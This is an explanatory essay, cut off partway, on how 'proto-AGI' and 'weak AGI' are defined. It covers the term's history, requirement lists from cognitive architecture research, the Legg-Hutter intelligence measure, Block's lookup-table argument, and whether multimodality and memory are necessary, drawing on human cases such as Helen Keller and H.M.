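# Proto-AGI and Weak AGI: Definitions by Combined Features and the Dispute over the Threshold

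## What "proto-AGI" and "weak AGI" have meant

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Many recent systems fall between the two, and people have begun describing them by putting a qualifier before "AGI". Two of these labels are easily confused. "Proto-AGI" presents a system as an early or incomplete form of AGI, or as something AGI could grow out of. "Weak AGI" presents it as already general, but only at a modest human level. No institution has fixed the meaning of "proto-AGI", and the best-known version of "weak AGI" is a question about "weakly general AI" on the forecasting site Metaculus.

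### Where the term AGI came from

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. The paper warned that molecular manufacturing and "advanced artificial general intelligence" could set off an arms race. Gubrud used the term for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a person in nearly any industrial or military operation, from running a mine to planning a battle. These systems did not have to be conscious, as long as they could do the job.

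The phrase did not spread from there. In 2001 or 2002 (accounts differ), Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011), the working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Goertzel recalled thinking that the name lacked pizazz, but also that "Real AI" was unfair because narrow AI is real too.

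The book, usually cited as Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), defines AGI differently from Gubrud. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, quotes its definition, which says that AGI systems have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were built. Gubrud's definition is about whether a machine could take over the work, while Goertzel and Pennachin's is about what it could do with an unfamiliar problem. People who argue about AGI today often repeat this difference without knowing it.

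To many of the researchers who adopted the name, "AGI" was simply the original "AI" with a "G" added. Wang (2007), a long-standing member of the field, describes in the online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* how AI began with the goal of building thinking machines and how most of the discipline turned to special-purpose programs in the 1970s and 1980s. About 40 of the dissenters met at a workshop in 2006, and yearly conferences followed from 2008. Some also used the term for a way of building such machines. The LessWrong Wiki's *Artificial general intelligence* records a sense in which "AGI" meant a design that mixes modules of different types, and links it chiefly with Goertzel. So the idea that general intelligence might come from combining the right parts is about as old as the field.

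### Some technical words

Most of the systems that people now argue about are built around a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which may be a whole word or only part of one. It produces a whole answer by repeating this many times. A great many numbers in the program, called weights, determine what it predicts. Developers train the model by running it over huge amounts of text and adjusting the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. After release, the weights normally stay fixed, and conversations with users don't change them.

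During a conversation, the model can use only what fits in its context window, the text and other data it can take into account at one time. The window works as a kind of short-term memory, so an instruction at the top of a long exchange has an effect only while it is still in the window. Longer-lasting memory has to come from changed weights or from outside the model.

The outside part is the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, stored notes and repeated calls. A harness can summarise an exchange that has grown too long and feed the summary back in so the work can continue. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got its most spectacular result inside such a system, and that critics call the surrounding software scaffolding while supporters call it intelligence.

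People usually make such comparisons with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark can be contaminated, meaning that its tasks or their solutions were in the training text, and a high score may then show little more than that the model had seen them before. Burnell and colleagues therefore ask for private test sets, which developers cannot train on even by accident.

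### Proto-AGI, from prototype to verdict

The older use of "proto-AGI" comes from researchers who were trying to build AGI. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, writes of "relatively practical proto-AGI systems" that emerged from the work of Marcus Hutter. Hutter defined an ideal agent, AIXI, by combining a theory of rational choice with a theory of prediction that covers every computable pattern. The definition is exact, but no computer can run it. Hutter's students and others have built limited versions that can run, and Goertzel applies the term to these. Much like "prototype" in engineering, it indicates what the builders were aiming for, but very little about how well the systems perform.

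In the newer use, "proto-AGI" is a rating that observers give to other people's models. This use developed around GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. In July of that year, the Marginal Revolution blog post *gpt 3 etc* (2020) offered two rough criteria for AGI: passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and solving general problems. It judged that GPT-3's performance in a text adventure game met preliminary versions of both. The post expressed the idea of proto-AGI but did not use the term.

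The word came a month later, and in between the two uses. Gao (2020), in *Building AGI Using Language Models*, denied that GPT-3 was AGI, since it had no memory of past interactions and could not pursue a goal, but thought that somebody might build a proto-AGI around such a model. The reasoning starts from what training rewards. Spelling and grammar give the easy gains in predicting text. A model that already has those can improve only by staying on topic, then by being logically consistent, and in the end by getting the world and human behaviour right, because what people write depends on all of these. Improvement has a floor, the Shannon entropy of the language, which is the average number of bits needed to specify a piece of text:

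H(X) = −Σ P(x) log P(x)

No predictor can do better than this on average, and a model that reached this limit would write text that nobody could distinguish from a person's. Gao argued that it would have to acquire a usable model of the world as it approached that limit.

Gao proposed turning the language model into an agent by surrounding it with ordinary software. The software would prompt the model in plain English for the actions possible in the current situation and their consequences. A search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, would play out many sequences of actions, average the results and choose an action. A running text summary would serve as memory, and other modules would turn screenshots into text and text into keystrokes. Gao called this more a thought experiment than something about to happen. He said that GPT-3 was not good enough at modelling the world, and that the assumption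 most likely to be wrong was that bigger models would be better at it. Still, the proposal now resembles an early sketch of a harness. The proto-AGI is the whole system, with the language model as one part.

Google DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* (2022) presented Gato, a single network that played Atari games, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm, and some readers called it proto-AGI outright. DeepMind did not. He (2022), reporting for the news site Synced, pointed out that the term "AGI" appears in neither the paper nor the company's blog post, which prefer "general-purpose agent". In *“A Generalist Agent”: New DeepMind Publication* (2022), a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, somebody asked whether it would be fair to call Gato AGI. One commenter answered yes, "sub-human-level AGI". Another, noting that Gato learned new tasks only from supervised data, preferred "proto-AGI" for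 a system that was not yet full AGI but was clearly general across many domains. A third agreed and wanted a sliding scale, on which a system would rise as its tasks became more varied and complex and as it needed less experience to solve them. "Sub-human-level AGI" is effectively weak AGI, so both notions were already competing to describe the same system.

Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about education, gave the most explicit of the recent verdicts in September 2026, the day after OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told reporters that people might come to see the model as the arrival of AGI, according to Axios in *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Bauschard answered in the subtitle of a post, "My Verdict: Proto-AGI". Bauschard credited Astra with agency, computer use, rapid learning, persistent reasoning and symbolic models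 of unfamiliar worlds, but found that the public evidence did not yet show that it could match people dependably in every kind of everyday situation, invent things in an open-ended way, or do better than people in most paid jobs.

Here "proto" means unfinished. This sense has a difficulty that the builders' sense avoids, because a critic can't say what is missing without knowing what finished AGI contains. Bauschard lists half a dozen rival senses of AGI in the same post, including an efficient learner, an economic worker and an inventor, and the missing items come from several of them. Someone who held only to the efficient-learner sense might find little missing. That same month, analysts at the research firm Forrester gave the model a weak-AGI verdict, counting it as AGI in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Both verdicts are opinions, and they disagree more about what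 to call Astra than about what it can do.

### Weak AI is something else again

The word "weak" also causes confusion because the philosopher John Searle had already used it in a different sense. In 1980 he distinguished weak AI, the claim that a program can simulate a mind and so help people study one, from strong AI, the claim that the right program would actually have a mind and understand things. Searle accepted the weak claim and attacked the strong one with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages convincingly by following written rules. The person understands none of the messages, and Searle held that a computer running a program is in the same position. His distinction does not depend on how many tasks a machine can do, so a system that outperformed every human at everything could still be only a simulation of a mind in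 his sense.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, later used "strong AI" for roughly what Goertzel calls AGI, with narrow AI as its opposite. Goertzel and Pennachin avoided the term partly because of Searle's use of it and partly because its natural opposite, "weak", seemed needlessly insulting to existing systems such as IBM's Deep Blue, which was a strong chess player. Some people still say "weak AI" when they mean narrow AI, and to them "weak AGI" must sound like a contradiction. There is no contradiction, because "weak" in "weak AGI" describes the system's level of performance, not its breadth.

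Breadth and level vary separately. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes the pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI came with language, and had already argued in 2023, with the computer scientist Peter Norvig, that it was here. Weak AGI combines wide breadth with a modest level, and once someone has specified how wide and how modest, a test can show whether a system qualifies. Proto-AGI in the ancestor sense is instead a forecast about what will descend from a system, and today's test scores are only indirect evidence for it.

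### How the two come apart

Goertzel's research software, from Webmind in the late 1990s through the Novamente Cognition Engine and OpenCog to the current OpenCog Hyperon, shows how a system could be proto-AGI without being weak AGI. These systems did some narrow practical work, and Goertzel also used them for experiments meant more to build understanding than to achieve impressive results. As late as 2021, Goertzel wrote that nobody had built a human-level AGI. Yet anyone who accepts the theory behind OpenCog can reasonably see it as an early form of AGI. Wang's list of representative AGI projects similarly leaves out AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion Go program, because the project was not clearly aimed at AGI, and includes research systems that few people outside the field have heard of.

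Weak results need not count against a system proposed as an ancestor of AGI. Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that an AGI should have the potential to solve any problem in any domain "given proper experience", which allows it to start out knowing very little. Neural networks, which underlie every current language model, produced only unimpressive, toy-scale examples for decades, as Goertzel points out, until there was enough computing power to make the ideas work. But a dead end can also produce only toy-scale examples for decades, so this precedent makes it unsafe to dismiss a prototype for weak results without giving any reason to believe in a particular one.

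The opposite case is a model that can do many things but, in its critics' view, does not lead toward AGI. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued this about Gato. Gato learned from recorded examples of successful performance, so the participant argued that a larger version would need more examples too, and that most of the added intelligence would be in those examples. The participant expected Gato's abilities to keep improving steadily until methods that could experiment, plan in simulation and adjust themselves overtook it. Another participant objected that a model with fixed weights can still learn from its context window. The reply was that Gato's window held only about a thousand tokens, so it could not keep what it learned for long.

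That exchange was about a 2022 system, and not all of it applies to a model that Bauschard credits with rapid learning. A more general doubt concerns Gao's premise that predicting text well enough requires a model of the world. Supporters of the premise point to an experiment in which researchers trained a network only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and could then read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. The Gradient's essay *AGI Is Not Multimodal* accepts the result but denies that it generalises. Othello is a game of symbols that happens to have physical pieces, so the moves completely determine the position. Nobody has shown that descriptions in language determine the state of the physical world in the same way.

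Astra's gains in symbolic world modelling do not settle this, because the doubt is about the physical side. A critic with this doubt can accept that a language model is broad, useful and as good as an ordinary person at many tasks, and therefore counts as weak AGI, while still expecting AGI to develop from some other kind of system. Agüera y Arcas disagrees, arguing that mastering language leads to an ever wider range of abilities, partly because a model that handles language can use other programs for tasks it does badly. So the two sides could agree on every benchmark score and still disagree about whether the model is a proto-AGI.

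## Defining a system by its parts, its abilities or its results

Whether a system is an unfinished AGI depends on what a finished one would be, and people define that in three ways. Some list parts, such as a memory store. Some list abilities, such as remembering what a user said last month. Others name only a result, such as doing most paid jobs, and leave open how a system achieves it. Gubrud's 1997 definition was based on a result, while Goertzel and Pennachin's was based mostly on abilities.

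"A combination of multimodality, memory, reasoning and learning" can be read as at least two definitions, because each of the four words can mean either a part of a system or an ability.

| Feature | Read as a part | Read as an ability |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodality | An image encoder feeds the language model | The system can explain a chart |
| Memory | A database keeps notes between sessions | The system recalls next month what a user told it today |
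| Reasoning | A search procedure explores several lines of thought | The system reaches valid conclusions on unfamiliar problems |
| Learning | A training process updates the weights after release | The system gets better at a task with practice |

A system's parts do not always match its abilities. An agent may have a database of notes but fail to consult it, while another without a database may still recall last month's conversation if its context window is long enough to hold it.

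Writers often switch between these kinds of definition without saying so. Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Beyond Tokens*, define AGI by its ability to reason and learn at a human level across many domains without retraining for each task. They then shift to defining it by its parts, arguing that true intelligence comes from combining memory and reasoning in modular, interacting components, and that language models' lack of persistent memory is an architectural limit that increasing their size will not remove.

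### Requirement lists from cognitive architecture

The best-developed lists come from research on cognitive architectures, which began as a way of explaining human minds. In *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989) define an architecture as the fixed system of mechanisms that underlies and produces cognitive behaviour. They took the idea from computing, where the architecture is the hardware that makes a machine programmable. A person's goals, knowledge and task explain much of their behaviour, but the architecture also has visible effects, such as memory errors, slips of the tongue and the speed of thought.

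Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, wanted researchers to judge a proposed architecture by everything it has to support, and he published several versions of a list of functional criteria. The 1989 version has ten: the system must behave flexibly, pursue goals rationally, work in real time, cope with a rich and detailed environment, use symbols and abstractions, use language, learn from experience, acquire abilities through development, live autonomously in a social community, and have some awareness of itself. Nearly all of these describe what a system's parts must make possible, rather than the parts themselves. The entry on symbols is ambiguous, since "use symbols" can mean handling abstract ideas or having a particular kind of internal machinery. A neural network researcher can accept the first requirement and reject the second.

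Laird and Wray (2010), in *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI*, used the same method for building machines. They began with eight characteristics of the environments, tasks and agents that matter for human-level intelligence, and derived twelve requirements for an architecture from them. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, a roadmap published in *AI Magazine*, adopted both lists with small changes. The environment they describe is complex, dynamic and open, so the agent can't rely on a fixed library of objects and events. Other agents affect how well it does, its computing resources are limited, and it has to operate for a long time. Such an agent needs large bodies of diverse knowledge, beliefs that don't depend on what it currently perceives, knowledge about its own thinking, and the ability to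 learn while it works. One of the twelve requirements, however, names a mechanism, which is to "realize a symbol system".

The requirement that best separates general from narrow systems is that new tasks must not require reprogramming. Adams and colleagues illustrate it with Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011. Moving Watson to insurance or call-centre work would have taken significant reprogramming, which they compare to brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task. Laird and Wray had asked for a fixed structure across all tasks. Adams and colleagues relaxed this in their roadmap, allowing the structure to change dramatically as long as the system, not a programmer, made the changes.

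Laird and Wray believed that their twelve requirements were necessary for human-level intelligence but not yet sufficient. They also warned that it may be impossible to extend an architecture that meets some of the requirements to meet the rest without losing the ones it already meets. So a proto-AGI that meets seven of the twelve is not necessarily more than halfway to AGI, and its design may never be able to meet all of them.

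Some more recent lists specify the parts a system should have. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, proposed an agent with six modules in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, a world model predicts the results of possible actions, and a cost module scores how undesirable those results would be. An actor searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost, a short-term memory keeps track of states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other five modules to the task at hand. LeCun's criticism of language models follows from this design. They choose the next token, whereas his agent would predict the consequences of several actions and choose among them. He has argued that language models lack an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory,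 reasoning and planning, or have them only in a primitive form.

Seth Herd, in *Real AGI* (2024), starts instead from the observation that people can think about anything with some success. Herd argues that this implies most of the other abilities. Thinking about anything includes thinking about one's own thinking, new topics require learning on the job, and gathering useful information almost requires acting independently. The result is an acronym, REAL, for reasoning, reflective entities with autonomy and learning. (It has an R too many, and Herd remarks that one could go if anybody wanted a nicer acronym.)

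Herd also divides learning into parts, listing at least four kinds of continuous learning in people, each with a counterpart in an agent built on a language model. The context window serves as working memory. Updating the weights from experience would supply lasting knowledge and habits. A searchable store of text is a poor version of episodic memory, the memory of particular events. Further reinforcement learning during use, in which the system adjusts itself according to reward, would play the role of dopamine in the brain. By Herd's count, agents in September 2024 had "one and a fraction" of the four.

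Herd's account describes a result, the abilities it requires and some mechanisms that might supply them. The abilities follow from the result almost by logic alone, but the choice of mechanisms is a guess about engineering. Somebody could accept the rest of the account and build the memory another way.

### Definitions by results

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI, proposed in 2005 that human-level AI would mean that machines could do most of the tasks that people do for pay. Adams and colleagues took this as their practical goal because they thought human intelligence was too varied for any fine-grained measure. But thousands of special-purpose programs, one for each job, would together meet the literal definition without any of them being general. Nilsson did not want that, so he asked for general-purpose, educable systems that could learn any of the jobs. This added the ability to learn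 to a definition based only on results.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, published in 2007, builds generality into the result. It scores an agent by how well it achieves goals across all the environments that a computer could generate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent. The formula treats it as a rule that takes everything the agent has observed so far and gives its next action.
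- μ is an environment, which is anything that responds to actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
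- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives less weight to environments that take longer programs to describe. Reward from an environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long is multiplied by 1/1,024, and at 20 bits it is multiplied by about a millionth. Simple environments therefore dominate the score, but every environment has some weight, and an agent that does well at one game and badly everywhere else can't get a high score.

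The formula does not depend on how an agent works, because π enters it only through the rewards it earns. Two agents that would act alike in all circumstances get the same score, even if one runs on neurons and the other on a list of rules. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, cannot be run. The measure also sets no score at which an agent becomes an AGI.

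*Redefining AGI* (2025), a preprint that offers its own definition and a prototype, lists as one of the measure's gaps that it does not specify how an agent should learn, store knowledge or reason. The measure indeed does not explain how to build an agent, but it is meant to compare every possible agent, and it could not do so if it assumed how any of them worked.

### Abilities and Marr's levels

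Burnell and colleagues define AGI by abilities. Their taxonomy of ten cognitive faculties focuses on what a system accomplishes, "not on how it does so", so it stays neutral about how the system is built. For this distinction they cite the vision scientist David Marr, whose 1982 book *Vision* separated three levels at which an information-processing system can be described. The computational level is what the system works out and why, the algorithmic level is how it represents information and what steps it takes, and the implementation level is its physical machinery. At the computational level, for example, a cash register adds prices. Its algorithm may add decimal digits from right to left and carry, and its machinery may be gears or electronic circuits.

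Memory as an ability belongs to Marr's top level, while whether a system keeps a database or changes its weights belongs to the levels below. Marr thought a full understanding of vision needed all three levels, so his framework doesn't justify ignoring the lower two. Burnell and colleagues can stop at the top level because they want to measure systems rather than explain them.

Even they sometimes define an ability by more than its results. They define reasoning as drawing valid conclusions "by applying logical principles", and metacognition as including a system's knowledge of its own processes. A person marking the answers can see whether a conclusion is valid, but not whether the system reached it by applying a principle.

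They also distinguish abilities from results. A car that identifies hazards correctly but slowly is unsafe, so they treat speed as a separate measure, along with how willing a system is to take risks. They recommend testing a system on the actual work before anybody relies on it, because high scores on memory and reasoning do not guarantee that it will do a particular job well.

### The case for looking inside

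The main argument for defining AGI by its architecture has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Two systems could behave exactly alike in every situation while only one of them was intelligent.
2. What separates them must then be how they process information.
3. Intelligent processing depends on particular parts, such as a memory store, a reasoning module and a learning mechanism.
4. So a definition of AGI should require those parts.

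The philosopher Ned Block defended the claims about behaviour and processing in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He argued against the idea behind the Turing test, which he stated in its strongest form: a system has conversational intelligence if it is disposed to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say to it. He allowed that "sensible" could be defined without circularity, and he showed that a reworded version of the idea escapes the standard objections to behaviourism, the view that mental states are nothing more than dispositions to behave.

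Block then described a machine that satisfies the definition without being intelligent. Programmers write out and store every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with exactly the exchange so far and prints the next line. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) quotes Block's description of the programmers as working "with a very large grant and a lot of mechanical help". The machine's replies are always sensible, but all it does is look up lines. Block concluded that the intelligence in the replies belonged to the programmers.

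The machine is a problem for definitions by results. Legg and Hutter's set E includes an environment that awards points for sensible replies in an hour's conversation. The machine would score as high there as a person who gave the same replies.

Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and Psychologism* (2005), agreed that the machine lacks intelligence but denied that its inner processes show this. Ben-Yami compared it to a man who woos somebody by reciting poetry that another person whispers to him. The man says only what he is told to say, which Ben-Yami counted as a fact about his linguistic behaviour. If so, the machine does not behave exactly as an intelligent speaker does, and the argument's first premise is false. This doesn't help anyone running a test, because a judge reading typed replies can't tell that someone else supplied the words.

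A more practical objection concerns size. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, worked out how much storage a modest version of the machine would need. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10^400 possible conversations of 100 words. One stored response to each, at about 1,300 bits, makes about 10^403 bits, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Choi also proposed a measure, intelligence density, that gives such a machine almost nothing:

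I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

Here N(S) is the number of independent outputs that system S can produce, meaning outputs that can't be predicted from one another, and C(S) is the length of its full description in bits. The lookup machine has a density of about 10^−400. A short multiplication program stays the same length however long the numbers get, while the number of answers it can produce grows without limit, so its density grows too. Choi uses "knowing" only for systems of this second kind.

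Since the giant table can't exist, anyone who sees a real system answer a wide range of new questions sensibly can conclude, without looking inside, that it isn't such a table. *Representation in large language models* (2025) similarly argues that the lookup-table account of actual language models is highly implausible in the cases it discusses. A smaller worry is that a model may have memorised the answers to a particular benchmark, but testing it on private, unseen questions deals with most of that. So Block's argument still bears on what "intelligent" means, but it gives testers little reason to inspect a system's parts.

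The premise about particular parts is weaker, and Block's own paper contains a counterexample. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose psychological mechanisms turn out to be very different from ours. For example, our minds might reason directly on sentences, while theirs first translate each sentence into logical notation. He says that denying them intelligence because of this difference would be "crude human chauvinism". His lookup machine shows that one kind of inner process disqualifies a system, but an enormous range of others might still qualify. Choi's measure also depends on what is inside a system, but only on the length of its description, so it doesn't require a memory module.

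Newell and colleagues, working in the architecture tradition, had reached a compatible view. They thought that an immense variety of architectures could support intelligence, and that the programs running on an architecture obscure its effects on behaviour. A list of parts is therefore a poor guide to what a system will do.

Language agents show why it is difficult to define a system by its parts. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compared ten older architectures with modern agents and found that the label "memory" covers saved checkpoints, event logs, searchable stores, the text currently in the context window and libraries of executable skills. They grade how fully an agent implements a mechanism on a five-step scale. At the lowest step, the mechanism is only a name, such as "reflection". The next three steps are an operation the agent can call, such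 as a memory interface, then explicit stored state, then a trigger that carries out the control action automatically. At the top step, experience changes how the system will act in future, and storing text without such a change does not qualify. Requiring the top grade would exclude the emptiest uses of "memory", but the definition would then depend on what the system does as well as on its parts.

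Inferring that a system lacks an ability because it lacks a certain part is also risky. Qureshi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that systems built on next-token prediction lack causal reasoning and goal-directed behaviour, and that further scaling could not supply them. Yet they report that Tree of Thoughts, a method that has a model explore and evaluate several lines of reasoning, raised GPT-4's success rate on a combinatorial puzzle from 4% to 74% without changing the underlying model. The gain fits their case for adding components, but it also shows that a model's design alone reveals little about what a system containing it can do. A year later, Bauschard credited GPT-6 Astra with persistent reasoning and rapid learning.

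### Checklists that are easy to meet

A definition that asks only whether features are present, without saying how much of each, is very easy to satisfy. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, writes the idea as a formula:

AGI = α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + αₙAₙ, with every α greater than 0

Each A is a quality on some chosen list, and each α is the degree to which the system has it, which can be any positive amount. Bui admits that one can set the threshold so low that present systems pass, and writes that "in a sense, we already have AGI" and that the problem is how effective it is. The same paper argues that neural networks can't become AGI at any scale, so Bui doesn't mean this as praise for those systems. To be useful, the formula would need a minimum for each α and a reason for choosing that list of qualities over another.

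The preprint *Redefining AGI* defines AGI as a system that acquires knowledge autonomously, reasons over it and transfers it between domains, while staying aligned with human goals. The definition also requires a modular architecture with components for memory, learning, reasoning and self-improvement. Block's hypothetical Martians, who are intelligent but process information differently from humans, might fail this definition only because their minds are built differently.

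The prototype, QwiXAGI, uses Google's Gemini model through its API. It adds a structured store of facts, prompts that require step-by-step reasoning, a routine that edits the store when a user corrects an answer, and some safety filters. Each component the definition requires therefore has a piece of software with a matching name. Users taught it 52 items from mathematics, logic, biology and everyday planning. The preprint reports a "Generality Index" of 0.77, an average of seven scores between 0 and 1, and concludes that AGI "can be demonstrated meaningfully even with today's tools".

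The scores are weak evidence even of what they are supposed to measure. One is the share of unseen tasks that the system solved, which the preprint defines as tasks the system never met in training. But Gemini does the reasoning, and its training text must have covered prime numbers and much else that users then taught the prototype. The preprint also reports that QwiXAGI did better than ordinary prompting without a memory. That might show that the memory store is useful, but this is a much smaller claim than having built AGI.

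Four of the seven results reported for the prototype also look more like copied examples than measurements, though coincidence is possible. They match values in the preprint's worked examples, which apply its formulas to small sample tables offered as templates. One is a safety score of 0.96, for which the example assumes 2 unsafe outputs in 50. Another is a memory score of 0.80, which the example gets by counting 16 correct recalls out of 20. The sample table lists 18, which would give 0.90, so the reported result matches a counting mistake.

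Even accurate figures would not have settled much, because the definition requires standardised benchmarks but no minimum score or comparison with people. A Generality Index of 0.4 would also have met it.

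## Whether multimodality, memory, reasoning and learning are each required

A good way to find out whether general intelligence requires a feature is to look for a person who lacks it. If that person is plainly intelligent, the feature may be useful but is not necessary. Human cases are limited evidence about machines, which can lack things no living person has lacked, but they are a stricter test of the four features than a checklist.

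### Multimodality

A system is multimodal if it handles more than one kind of input or output, such as text, images, sound or actions. Burnell and colleagues point out that people reach text only through another sense, by seeing print or feeling braille, while a language model takes it in directly as tokens. They therefore treat text as a separate modality for AI systems, and ask that an AGI understand a passage at least as well as a person who reads it on a page. Under this definition, a model that only reads and writes has one modality, and it would become multimodal if it could also process photographs.

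One argument for requiring several modalities is that ordinary tasks involve more than text. People read charts, hear that a customer is angry and notice that a stack of boxes is about to fall, while a text-only system needs somebody to describe these things to it. A deeper reason is that language may not determine the state of the physical world, a doubt raised in The Gradient. If it doesn't, no amount of text would teach a system how that world works.

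Neither sight nor hearing can be a requirement for general intelligence, because a plausible definition must include people like Helen Keller and Nicholas Saunderson. Keller, the American writer, lost her sight and hearing to an illness at 19 months and had only home-made signs until a teacher began spelling words into her hand when she was six. She graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904 and wrote several books. Saunderson, blind from infancy, held Isaac Newton's former chair of mathematics at Cambridge and lectured on optics.

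Keller still had touch, smell and movement, however, and she learned the word "water" while water ran over her hand. Her case shows that general intelligence doesn't require sight or hearing, but not that a single channel of input would be enough. No person has ever had text as their only input, so human cases can't settle whether a text-only system could be generally intelligent.

Burnell and colleagues similarly write in a footnote that a system may not need to perceive every modality to behave intelligently, although each extra one probably helps. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose more than thirty contributors include Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, is stricter. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides this into ten abilities worth 10% each. Visual processing and auditory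 processing are two of the ten, and images and sound also account for most of the points under working memory. A system that could neither take in nor produce images or sound would therefore score 72% at most, and the paper reserves the name AGI for 100%.

They could answer that they are describing abilities that well-educated adults frequently have, and that a few blind scholars don't change what is frequent. That fairly describes the usual human profile, but it gives no reason to think that intelligence needs sight. They also leave out touch and motor skill because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors", but eyes are sensors too. The visual category is partly justified because some of its tasks, such as choosing the flat pattern that folds into a given cube, test spatial reasoning. But people blind from birth can mentally rotate shapes they have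 felt, so a tester could present many of these tasks in another form to a system without vision.

AI systems' test scores can depend heavily on how a problem is presented. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), by Laura Hiscott and Adam Khoja, who also worked on *A Definition of AGI*, discusses Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test made of picture puzzles. The top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text descriptions than when they received the images, and with text they beat most people. An engineer found that enlarging the grids in ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from coloured grids, sharply lowered the models' scores even though the logic stayed the same. Khoja and Hiscott concluded that the models had more trouble seeing the puzzles than solving them.

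GPT-5, released in August 2025, already handled images and sound, so the question for current leading systems is how well they perceive. Khoja and Hiscott reported that GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of a spatial reasoning benchmark, up from 43.8% for a model released fifteen months earlier. People average 88.9%. The best models of that time were only slightly better than chance at judging whether a video showed something physically possible. These figures are more than a year old, and at that rate of improvement they probably understate what late-2026 systems can do. Bauschard credited GPT-6 Astra with computer use in September 2026. AI systems can also perceive through lidar, a sense people lack, which measures distance with laser light.

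### Memory and the case of H.M.

Engineers use the word "memory" for several arrangements. One is the context window, whose contents the model loses when the session ends. Another is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches text stored outside the model for passages that look relevant to a request and adds them to the context window, where the model reads them like text the user typed.

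A system has lasting storage if what it encounters in use still affects it weeks later, whatever the mechanism. Hendrycks and colleagues define lasting storage as the ability to "stably acquire, consolidate, and store new information from recent experiences". Their sample questions include what was on the grocery list and how yesterday's draft of a novel ended. A system without this ability has to relearn its situation in every session. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "amnesia" and think it is perhaps the most significant bottleneck on the way to AGI.

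Human amnesia offers a test of whether memory is required. Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until his death in 2008, had epileptic seizures so severe that he could not work. In September 1953, when Molaison was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner side of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reports that after the operation he could not learn his family's new address, although he remembered the old one perfectly. He read the same magazines repeatedly without finding them familiar. Half an hour after eating lunch in front of the psychologist Brenda Milner, he did not remember having eaten.

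When Milner tested H.M. in April 1955, he gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27. His IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation, and a large set of tests found no deficit in perception, abstract thinking or reasoning. His memory quotient, however, was 67, where about 100 is typical. Scoville and Milner wrote that a casual observer would have taken him for a fairly normal person. His intelligence didn't decline later either. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives his IQ as 116 at age 44 and 112 at 71 or 72.

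H.M.'s case shows that an adult can remain generally intelligent after losing almost all ability to form new lasting memories. He still had 27 years of stored knowledge to reason with, so his case doesn't show that a person could become intelligent without that ability.

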